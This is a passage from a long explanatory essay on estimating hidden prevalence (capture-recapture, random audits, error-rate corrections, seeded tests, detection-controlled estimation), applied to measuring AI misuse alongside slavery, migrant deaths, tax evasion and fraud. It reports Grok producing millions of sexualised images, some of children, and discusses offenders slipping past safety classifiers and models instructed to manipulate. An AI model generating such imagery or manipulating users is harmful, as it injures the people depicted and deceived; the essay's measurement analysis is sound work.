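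Binette and Steorts tested the method against known totals. For example, the UK local authorities listed 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. A researcher can set aside the local authorities' list, apply the method to the overlaps among the other lists for those 40 people, and check whether it gives an estimate of 94. Binette and Steorts ran 11 tests like this on British, Dutch and Australian data. They excluded one from their summary because its lists didn't overlap at all. In the other 10, an updated version of Silverman's procedure produced intervals that contained the true number 90% of the time, and its estimates were typically about 16% too low.

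They called these results highly encouraging, but at least one organisation already knew about each person in the tests. People whom no organisation ever finds may be much harder to catch, and the tests cannot show how well the method counts them. The UK estimate was also sensitive to the rule for adding links. A slight change in that rule widened the interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000, and Binette and Steorts thought the narrower interval was probably a fluke.

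Reasonable analyses of the same 2,744 people therefore give central estimates from about 5,500 to 23,000. ONS's *Modern slavery in the UK* (March 2020) concluded that there was no suitable way to count victims in the country accurately, and ONS advised against repeating the 2014 exercise. Silverman, who worked with ONS on the publication, wrote in ONS's *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that his estimate had always been tentative and was now several years old. However, reviewers of UK estimation methods, writing in Policing Insight, still count multiple systems estimation among the best available, alongside carefully designed surveys.

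Whitehead and colleagues proposed that researchers stop estimating the total and instead track the recorded number of victims over time, adjusting for known changes in detection. This returns to Quetelet's assumption that the share of cases caught is constant or changes in known ways. That assumption is easier to explain than a three-way interaction, and outsiders can at least look for evidence against it, but the method doesn't estimate how many victims there are.

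### Hidden migrant deaths in the Mediterranean

In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) had to estimate both how many fatal incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them. Their data came from the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's migration agency. It listed 1,562 incidents and 25,712 people dead or missing on the route between February 2014 and December 2025.

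The database is a single list, but each entry names the sources that reported the incident. Zens and Sigman used those names to build four lists. International organisations such as UN agencies reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, charities and rescue groups 17%, and government bodies 11%.

Their model handles unequal capture by sorting incidents into hidden groups. Incidents in each group share the same chance of appearing on each list and a typical number of deaths. One group might be large shipwrecks that everyone reports, and another small dinghies that sink far from any witness. The model treats the lists as independent within a group, so any correlation between lists comes from differences between groups. The mix of groups can change from season to season. For each incident it adds to the total, the model also draws a plausible number of deaths.

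The estimated totals were 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths, which means the database included 53% to 72% of incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths. Incidents with few deaths had a slightly more than 60% chance of being recorded, compared with about 75% for large ones. Because the missing incidents were smaller than the recorded ones, multiplying the 25,712 known deaths by the ratio of estimated to recorded incidents would have overstated the death toll. An estimate of AI misuse that scaled up the losses from known scams would have the same problem.

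Zens and Sigman repeated the analysis with three and five lists and with several ways of dividing up the years, and nearly all the results fell close to the original range. But every version used the same database, whose staff may stop noting sources once they have confirmed an incident. This would make the lists seem to overlap less than they do. Zens and Sigman expect such omissions to make their estimate of unrecorded incidents too low, but the two-list formula suggests they would make it too high. If the provider and platform in the earlier example shared 60 networks but the compiler forgot to note the platform as a source for 20 of them, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 400 × 280 ÷ 40, or 2,800. Anyone applying this design to a database of AI incidents would have to check for the same kind of omission.

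### What AI misuse would require

Published totals are not enough for capture-recapture. If one company announces 400 networks and another announces 300, outsiders can't estimate the true total, because they don't know how many networks both companies found. The companies would have to compare individual cases and agree on what counts as one. Networks would be a better unit than accounts, since a company that finds one account in a network will usually find others. Whitehead and colleagues raised a similar concern about trafficking victims who travel with family or friends, because finding one often leads to finding the rest.

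An analyst can estimate the total without learning who the users are. In modern slavery research, Silverman explains, a trusted person often matches the records and gives the statistician only the number of people in each combination of lists. For a study of New Orleans, the statisticians didn't know which organisations had supplied the lists. AI companies could use a shared secret key to convert phone numbers and payment details into codes, then send only the codes to a third party that counts the matches. This protects privacy but fails to match offenders who use different details on each service, and every missed match inflates the estimate.

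Two AI providers also have different users. Suppose 5,000 scammers use only one provider's model, 5,000 use only the other's and 2,000 use both. If each provider catches 10% of the scammers on its service, each list will have 700 names, and about 20 names will be on both. The formula gives 24,500, about twice the true total of 12,000, because most of the people on one list could never have appeared on the other. A provider could avoid this by comparing two ways of finding misuse on its own service, such as automatic flags and user reports. It would have to let both run before banning anyone, which would give dangerous accounts more time to do harm, or at least record which accounts each method would have caught.

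Shared tips would be harder to deal with. OpenAI followed up WhatsApp's lead on the Cambodian scam network, then passed information about it to other companies and the authorities. If WhatsApp and OpenAI both listed the network, the match would reveal little about how thoroughly either company searches, because OpenAI found it with WhatsApp's help. Any company that acted on OpenAI's information would add another such match.

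To correct for this, each company would have to record how it first learned of every case. Even then, the company might have found some of the tipped cases later without the tip. In the earlier example, removing all 30 tipped networks from the provider's list gives an estimate of 3,700, and leaving them all in gives 2,000. If the provider would have found half of them anyway, the estimate is 385 × 300 ÷ 45, or about 2,570. Companies also have good reason to share more tips, because it stops more scams. Whitehead and colleagues noticed the same conflict in work on slavery, where organisations that compare their lists will naturally start to cooperate, which undermines the method.

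A random sample can serve as the second list and make the two independent by design. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, developed this approach to count recurrences of breast cancer. They had an existing list of reported recurrences, some of them possibly wrong, and drew a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records specialists then checked. The checks showed what share of the reports were correct and how many recurrences the reports had missed. In simplified form, the estimate is

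**N = (reported cases × precision) + (cases found only in the sample ÷ the share of people sampled)**

The provider in the first example had 10 million accounts and flagged 11,990 of them, about 2,000 correctly. If it also checked a random 1% of all accounts, it would expect to find about 80 misused accounts that it had not flagged. The estimate would be 2,000 + 80 ÷ 0.01, or 10,000, which is the true total. Tips and careful offenders would no longer bias the result, as long as reviewers could recognise misuse whenever they saw it.

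## The view that only random samples of all use can measure misuse

The provider in the last example got the right total by checking a random 1% of its accounts as well as its list of flagged ones, but the random sample would have been enough. A random 1% of 10 million accounts would contain about 100 of the 10,000 misused ones, flagged or not, and multiplying by 100 gives 10,000. Auditors work this way, and in their view no other method is good enough, because every method that starts from caught cases has to assume something about the uncaught ones. Whoever draws a random sample sets every account's chance of selection, so a careful offender is as likely to be included as a careless one.

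A detector's figures can look reassuring even though they leave out the cases it missed. Facebook (2021) reported that its own systems, rather than users, had found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure. But this is a share of removed posts only. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and its systems found 970 of them, the figure is 97% whether the platform missed ten other posts or 100,000. Facebook acknowledged this limitation and said its most important measure was one based on sampling.

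In an audit, the provider picks a unit and a period, such as all conversations in March, and draws units at random. Reviewers label each one without knowing whether the detector flagged it. The estimated rate is the number of cases found divided by the number of units checked. If reviewers find *k* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly the estimate multiplied by 1.96 ÷ √*k*, as long as *k* is more than a few dozen. Finding 100 cases in 100,000 conversations therefore gives a rate of 0.1%, give or take about 0.02 percentage points. The margin is about the same whether the sample comes from 10 million conversations or 10 billion.

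### When the sample finds nothing

Misuse can exist even when a random sample contains no cases of it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random units contain no misuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it means that when a sample contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence.

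With 3,000 clean units, the limit is 0.1%. For a provider with 10 million accounts, that means up to 10,000 misused accounts, the number the provider in the example has. If it checked 3,000 accounts at random, it would find no misuse about one time in twenty.

Measuring a rare rate well takes far more work than that. The table shows how many units reviewers must check to find about 100 cases, and how long it takes at a minute per unit and about 1,700 working hours a year:

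| True rate | Units to check | Work for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 1,000 years |

For the rarest and most dangerous misuse, a full search makes more sense than a sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a search. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If they had instead read 3,000 random chats and found them all harmless, up to 133,000 dangerous ones could have remained. However, a full search finds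 only the misuse that the model can detect.

### Sampling by risk score

Misuse is easier to find among conversations that a detector rates as suspicious, so auditors can check a larger share of those and then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a provider had 10 million conversations last month, and its detector gave 100,000 of them a high risk score. Auditors check 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 9.9 million.

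Among the high scorers they find 40 cases. Each high scorer had a 1 in 20 chance of selection (5,000 ÷ 100,000), so each case found stands for 20, and the estimate for the group is 40 × 20, or 800. Each low scorer had a chance of only 1 in 1,980, so a case found there would stand for 1,980. This is *inverse-probability weighting*:

**estimated total = the sum, over all cases found, of 1 ÷ that case's chance of selection**

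Without the weights, the provider would see 40 cases in 10,000 conversations and put the total at 40,000, which is 50 times too high.

The reviewers find no misuse in their sample of 5,000 low-scoring conversations, so the estimate stays at 800 cases. But by the rule of three, the rate among low scorers could still be as high as 0.06%, or 5,940 cases among the 9.9 million. The total could be anywhere from about 800 to about 6,740, and the detector may give high scores to nearly all the misuse or to only 12% of it. A single case in the sample would have raised the estimate to 2,780. Most of the uncertainty comes from the conversations that the detector rates as safe.

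Checking more high scorers would not lower the limit on hidden cases. A plain random sample of 10,000 conversations would have included about 9,900 low scorers and, if these were all clean, would have cut the limit to 3,000. But it would have included only about 100 high scorers, too few to measure the misuse among them. To lower the limit to 800, reviewers would have to check about 37,000 low scorers and find no misuse.

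YouTube faces the same choice when it estimates its violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. Google paid the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, applied it to 4,000 sampled views from a made-up population:

| Risk group | Share of all views | Rate of violation | Share of the sample |
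|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 52.5% |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 20.7% |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 14.6% |
| High | 1% | 5% | 6.4% |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 5.9% |

These shares follow the standard rule of sampling each group in proportion to its size times √(rate × (1 − rate)). The high-risk group's share of the sample is over six times its share of all views, but more than half the sample still comes from the lowest-risk group. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain sample would need nearly 7,000 views to match it. The saving is useful but not huge, because a fifth of the violations are in the lowest-risk group.

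The rule also needs a guess at each group's rate before sampling. YouTube uses its results from the previous 90 days and updates them daily, and Barnett suggested that a shorter period might work better when rates change quickly. If a provider had found nothing in its low-scoring group and entered a rate of zero, the rule would assign that group no further samples. The provider therefore needs to keep a minimum sample in every group, even those that appear free of misuse.

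### Daily samples at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses this approach every day to measure the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score, plus a small constant that keeps the chance above zero even if the score is missing or very low.

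Since popular items are already more likely to enter the sample, only the scores need correcting afterwards. Leaving out the small constant, the estimate is

**share of views = (sum of 1 ÷ score over the violating items in the sample) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ score over all items in the sample)**

A violating item with a score of 0.5 adds 2 to the top line, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 100. One violation that the risk model rated as safe therefore counts as much as 50 that it rated as suspicious.

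In three policy areas, sampling by views and score found 6 to 11 times as many violations per item checked as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items to test how heavily sampling should favor high scores. Using the unmodified score narrowed the interval around the estimate by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power filled a fifth of the sample with violations, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

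They then made the simulated scores worse at separating violations from other content. The interval widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%. A worse detector therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, which is the main advantage over scaling up a detector's count. However, the simulated violations seldom had scores near zero. Violations by real offenders who know how to look harmless would have such scores, and an interval calculated from a sample that happened to miss them all would be too narrow.

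A language model labels the sampled items, using instructions that policy specialists have reviewed. Pinterest relies on the model for a policy only after its results agree closely enough with majority votes of three human reviewers. Humans then check a random part of each day's sample. Model labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human review, so Pinterest can afford 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy. That is typically enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next.

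False positives distort a sampled rate as well as a detector's count. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, wrongly labelling 0.1% of the innocent views roughly doubles the measured rate, whereas missing half the violations would halve it. Pinterest therefore designs its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. A provider that knows its labeller's error rates can also correct the estimate for those errors.

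Human labels also contain errors. Three reviewers voting together caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer. Compared with the single reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer in one policy area, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. Switching the labelling model could therefore look like a change in users' behaviour.

Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their estimates and confirmed user reports. Some people don't report harmful content because they went looking for it, and rare kinds of content produce few reports. A correlation can also be weak because the true rate barely changed, leaving mostly noise in both series. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using counts of user reports the way Quetelet used court records. The rates for sensitive policies remain confidential, so outsiders can study the method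 but not its main result.

### Tax returns and social media

The US tax authority, the IRS, has audited random samples of tax returns for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), an earlier programme required people to document every item on their return, which many found burdensome. Opposition in Congress led the IRS to adopt the National Research Program in 2000. Its random samples include people who paid correctly and people whose underpayment the IRS's usual tools for detecting income might miss.

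GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the IRS sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 in recent years as resources declined. The IRS now uses AI models to score returns before drawing them. For the 2021 sample, it drew 1,500 returns using a method that gave every return a chance of selection, then chose another 2,500 that were likely to produce large tax changes. Officials expect the smaller sample to make the overall estimate less certain despite the better targeting. The results also take years to produce, and the IRS did not publish its estimate for 2014–2016 until October 2022.

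Random selection doesn't help if the examiner overlooks unreported income. The IRS compares examiners who audited similar items, estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raises the results to that level. This increased the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and the part from sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion. Nearly half of the $278 billion comes from a statistical adjustment, which would be too low if even the best examiners miss some schemes and too high if they wrongly identify underpayment. The IRS can't check the adjustment by auditing the same person twice. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems from the regular examiners, so the adjustment may leave out whatever only the specialists would notice.

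Social media companies can label a sample much faster. Facebook (2019) compared its measure of harmful content to testing air for pollutants. It samples views of content, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once. The measure includes content that the company removed too late, wrongly left up or never detected. It shows how much harmful content people encounter, so it could stay the same when the number of harmful posts rises if hardly anyone sees the new ones. An AI provider must also choose what to sample. If it samples conversations, an account with 1,000 of them will turn up 1,000 times as often as an account with one, so a provider that wants to know the share of misused accounts should sample accounts.

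Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. YouTube's rates are similar. YouTube promised quarterly figures in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, and Barnett lists estimates of 0.17% to 0.20% for the five quarters up to early 2021, with margins of error of at most 0.015 percentage points, which cover only sampling error. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate leaves out spam and will rise if YouTube bans new kinds of content.

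Changes in labelling can also produce a false trend. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the measured rate of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter because reviewers had new training and procedures. Someone who saw only the two rates could have concluded that nudity had risen by about half. Meta has also begun using AI to measure these rates, which will make labels cheaper but could introduce other errors. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), Relins and Birks had a language model label nearly 3,000 British police logs for signs of mental illness, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model's labels varied between runs on the same text, and overall it found these signs more often than human reviewers did. Correcting for this took a lot of human work and still left considerable uncertainty.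 They used a small model that could run on the secure computer holding the data, so larger models may do better.

### Samples of AI use

Outsiders can sample an AI system's output if it is public. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, posts its images publicly. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% were sexualised, including 101 that showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the group's total of 4.6 million images, which implies about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Because the estimate for children is based on 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

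AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed another 20,000 or so Grok images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. With samples this large, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, so the difference from 65% must come from what each group counted or how it collected the images. Neither percentage is a misuse rate, because a sexualised picture of an adult doesn't always break a law or a rule, though the share showing sexualised children comes closer to one.

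Most conversations with chatbots are private, so only the provider can draw the sample. Anthropic has done this with Clio, which uses Claude to summarise conversations and group similar ones. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues applied it to a random sample of a million Claude.ai conversations and found, for example, that more than 10% were about developing websites and mobile apps. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a model could look through a million for less than $500. The reviewer-years in the earlier table therefore need not rule out a large audit.

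Tamkin and colleagues also used a random sample to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the average score in each group of conversations had a correlation of 0.71 with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with a CV or discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. A list of flagged conversations could not have revealed the missed translations. But Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poor at finding a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also don't report an overall rate of misuse.

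OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for some conversations that are sensitive but not misuse. It reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. A labeller that wrongly marked one message in 2,000 would produce about the same 0.05% figure even if no messages contained such signs. OpenAI did not describe how it chose the conversations or give margins of error, so these rates are harder to assess than YouTube's.

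Even a perfect reviewer can't always recognise misuse from a single conversation. OpenAI describes risks that become clear only over time, with signs spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, so reviewers labelling them one at a time would have found no misuse, however many they read.

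Sampling whole accounts would give reviewers more context, but they would have to read much more about each person. The sample would also usually miss a small network. If 50 accounts out of 10 million belong to a scam network, a random sample of 3,000 accounts has only a 1.5% chance of including any of them. And some users' intentions never appear in their messages, so reviewers couldn't distinguish a scammer who asks for help with a warm birthday message from anyone else who wants one.

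Privacy limits how much context a provider can look for. If one conversation in a thousand is misuse, reviewers who read 10,000 at random will read about 9,990 innocent ones, many of them personal. Clio reduces this problem by having a model write summaries without private details, discarding groups that contain too few accounts, and removing any summaries that still contain private information. An audit could reveal even less, since a model could label each conversation and pass on only the totals. Somebody would still have to read a few conversations to check the labels.

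Users may also worry that a provider will use the sample to punish them. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and takes no action against the sampled content or users. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off some of the privacy protections, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A provider that wanted public support for random audits could promise to follow Pinterest's rule, but it would need an exception for when it finds someone in immediate danger.

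Providers also leave some use out of their samples altogether. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through its API, from their published usage figures. Excluded conversations have no chance of selection, so weighting can't make up for their absence. If offenders moved from the consumer app to the API, a sample of the app would show misuse falling.

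As of late 2026, no AI provider appears to have published a misuse rate from a random sample of all use. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations and concluded that the prevalence of misuse other than child sexual abuse material remains unknown. Even for that material, providers mostly publish counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic publishes threat reports and figures on its enforcement. Meta publishes sampled rates for Facebook and Instagram, but those cover what people see on the platforms, not how they use Meta's AI models. Tamkin and colleagues mention that one reason for companies to keep such data private is that competitors could learn from it who their users are.

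## The view that a detector's known errors can correct its count

On this view, a provider can avoid the cost and intrusion of a random audit if it knows how often its detector misses misuse and how often it flags innocent use. It can then work back from the flagged count to the true total, as epidemiologists do with the results of an imperfect medical test.

### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the correction that now bears their names. It follows from the counting identity. Write *p* for the true rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Dividing the identity by the number of accounts gives

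flagged rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The right-hand side is the same as *f* + *p* × (*d* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *d* − *f* gives

**true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)**

The provider with 10 million accounts flagged 11,990 of them, or 0.1199%. Its detection rate was 20% and its false positive rate 0.1%. The formula gives (0.1199 − 0.1) ÷ (20 − 0.1), or 0.1%, which is the correct total of 10,000 misused accounts. But the answer changes a great deal if the provider is slightly wrong about its detector:

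| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed detection rate | Estimated misused accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 20% | 10,000 |
| 0.11% | 20% | about 5,000 |
| 0.12% | 20% | −50 |
| 0.10% | 10% | about 20,000 |

Overestimating the false-positive rate by one innocent account in 10,000 halves the estimate, because most of the flags are false and the formula has to subtract nearly all of them. The formula then divides by 0.199, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about five. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of language models as graders, found that small errors became large ones even when the denominator was about 0.44.

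*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains that a negative estimate means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the flagged rate. The paper applies the correction to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. With those error rates, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the estimate would have been below zero.

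A provider can largely avoid this problem by having reviewers check some of its flagged accounts to estimate precision. In the example, 2,000 of the 11,990 flags are correct, a precision of about 17%. Dividing 2,000 by the detection rate of 20% gives a total of 10,000 again. If reviewers checked 1,000 flagged accounts, the margin of error on precision would put the total between about 8,600 and 11,400. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because the missed cases are not among the flagged accounts.

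### Whether error rates carry over

Anyone who measures a detector's error rates on one dataset and applies them to another has to assume that the rates are the same in both. They can be the same even if misuse is more common in one dataset, because *d* describes only real cases and *f* only innocent ones. In simulations, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that the correction remained unbiased when the true rate was 50% in the data of interest and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the data used to measure the errors. This is useful for rare misuse, because a provider can measure its detector on a test set that is half misuse and apply the results where misuse is one account in a thousand.

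A detector's error rates do change if the cases themselves are different. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade the answers that two other models gave to exam questions. He summarised each judge by its detection rate minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the margin of error did not reflect the problem. A provider that measured its detector on English conversations and applied the result to every language could make the same mistake. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, often missed translated sexual text.

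People who use the formula often can't check whether the detector's error rates in the test set hold for the data they are correcting. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a classifier's count of similar pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers. In a test set built around reviews by AI, the classifier had found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged three of 94 others. The study assumed that these rates also held for pairs of human reviews. It called this assumption plausible but untested.

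The safest solution is to measure the errors on the same data that is being counted. Relins and Birks did this for their police logs by having humans review 250 passages that the model had labelled. Their correction cut the estimated share of incidents with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. But this requires new human labels, including for passages in which the model found nothing, and the formula was attractive mainly because it avoided that work.

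### Seeded tests

The most direct way to learn a detection rate is to plant known cases and see how many the detector finds. Testers write conversations that break the rules and mix them into ordinary use without telling the people who review the flags. If they plant 500 cases and the detector flags 100, its detection rate is 20%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. A provider that had caught 2,000 real cases would estimate the total at between about 8,500 and 12,100. Researchers have tested human markers the same way by submitting AI-written essays as student work.

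That range accounts only for chance and assumes that planted cases are as hard to find as real ones. Srivastav and colleagues built their test set by instructing models to be manipulative in some answers and not in others, so they knew which were which. The manipulation was overt and contained in a single answer, which they considered the easiest conditions for a detector. Even so, the results depended heavily on what the judge was told in advance. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of the manipulative answers when told which kind to look for, 33% when given a list of all ten kinds, and 52% when given no description. If a provider tested a detector under the first condition and used it under the last, it would assume a detection rate of 78% when the real rate was 48%, and its estimate of the total would be nearly 40% too low.

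The estimate also depends on the mix of planted cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 careless offenders each have a 50% chance of getting caught and 9,000 careful ones each have a 1% chance, so the provider catches about 590. If testers plant equal numbers of careless and careful cases, they will measure a detection rate of 25.5%, and the provider will estimate 590 ÷ 0.255, or about 2,300 offenders, instead of 10,000. Using a separate rate for each group would fix this if reviewers could tell which group each caught offender belonged to. This fix would not work for a kind of misuse that the testers never thought of.

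Offenders also adapt while test cases stay the same, so an old seeded test will tend to overstate the current detection rate. I usually expect the resulting estimate of total misuse to be too low, but it can also be too high, because professional testers may be better at hiding than the average offender.

Re-examining real cases can reveal what a detector missed without using artificial cases. In a 1976 study, the IRS had examiners recheck tax returns that colleagues had audited, using information about the taxpayers' income that auditors did not normally see. They found considerable evasion that the first audits had missed. Based on this and other studies, the IRS multiplied what its audits found by 1.0 to 3.28, depending on the type of income or deduction. Evasion that left no trace in the extra information still went uncounted.

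### Detection-controlled estimation

Comparing better and worse detectors can help show how much they miss. Suppose the IRS gives similar sets of tax returns to two examiners, and one finds evasion in 30% of them while the other finds it in 15%. At least 30% of the taxpayers must be evading, so the second examiner must be missing at least half the evasion.

The economist Jonathan Feinstein turned this idea into a statistical method. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) used data from more than 1,000 inspections to study safety violations while allowing for those that inspectors missed. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) gave the method its name, and *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991) applied it to IRS audits of returns for 1982 and 1985.

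His model has two equations. One predicts how much income a taxpayer hides, based on characteristics such as income, tax rate and whether the person owns a business or a farm. The other predicts what fraction of the hidden income the examiner finds, based on the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return and, for examiners with at least 15 cases, who the examiner was. The two equations have to explain the audit results together. For a return on which the examiner found nothing,

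chance of finding nothing = chance of no evasion + (chance of evasion × chance of missing all of it)

If the examiner found $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden $1,000, or $2,000 of which the examiner found half, or $4,000 of which the examiner found a quarter. The model adds up the probabilities of all such combinations. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the actual results of all the audits most likely.

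Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of all evasion. His multipliers for converting detected evasion to total evasion were 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. He estimated all unpaid tax for 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion the IRS had calculated from its re-examination study. He took the agreement as a reason for more confidence in both estimates. But both methods rely on what some examiner found, so they could agree and still miss the same evasion.

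Feinstein also acknowledged a deeper problem, which is that the same audit results can fit very different rates of evasion. Examiners will find evasion on 5% of returns if 10% of people evade tax and examiners catch half of them, or if half of all people evade and examiners catch a tenth. Comparing examiners shows their relative skill, but their absolute detection rates depend on how much evasion the best ones catch. Feinstein's model infers this from the assumed mathematical form of its equations, and different versions put the best examiners' detection rates anywhere from about 75% to over 90%. Examiners also seemed slightly worse at spotting overstated deductions than unreported income, which looked wrong to him because deductions leave a paper trail. The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen, so it would rate an overzealous examiner as a skilled one.

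The IRS now uses a version of this method to adjust the results of its random audits. IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) shows that the adjustment also changes who appears to be responsible for unpaid tax. People with true incomes below $50,000 accounted for 29% of the underreported tax before the adjustment and 21% after it. Their share fell because their income is mostly wages, which employers report and examiners can easily check. In the adjusted estimates, people with incomes above $1 million misreport a smaller share of their income than others do, but the IRS says this may be because even top examiners rarely find income hidden in offshore accounts, partnerships or digital assets.

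An AI provider could randomly assign conversations to different detectors or reviewers and compare how much misuse each one finds. This would identify the weak ones but miss offenders who had learned to get past even the best one, and those offenders are the most likely to remain on the service.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Sometimes an outside event greatly improves detection in one group but not another. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) used such an event to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected at large American companies. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards, and its other clients, about a fifth of large listed US companies, had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to look hard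 for old problems, as did journalists, investors and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

The share of companies caught committing fraud is the share that commit it times the detection rate. If Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, the share committing fraud cancels out when one group is divided by the other. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, their detection rate was 100%, which leaves

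**normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught**

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the offenders could not have known that scrutiny was about to increase. They used four measures of misconduct:

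| Measure | Companies caught | Estimated normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts restated for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
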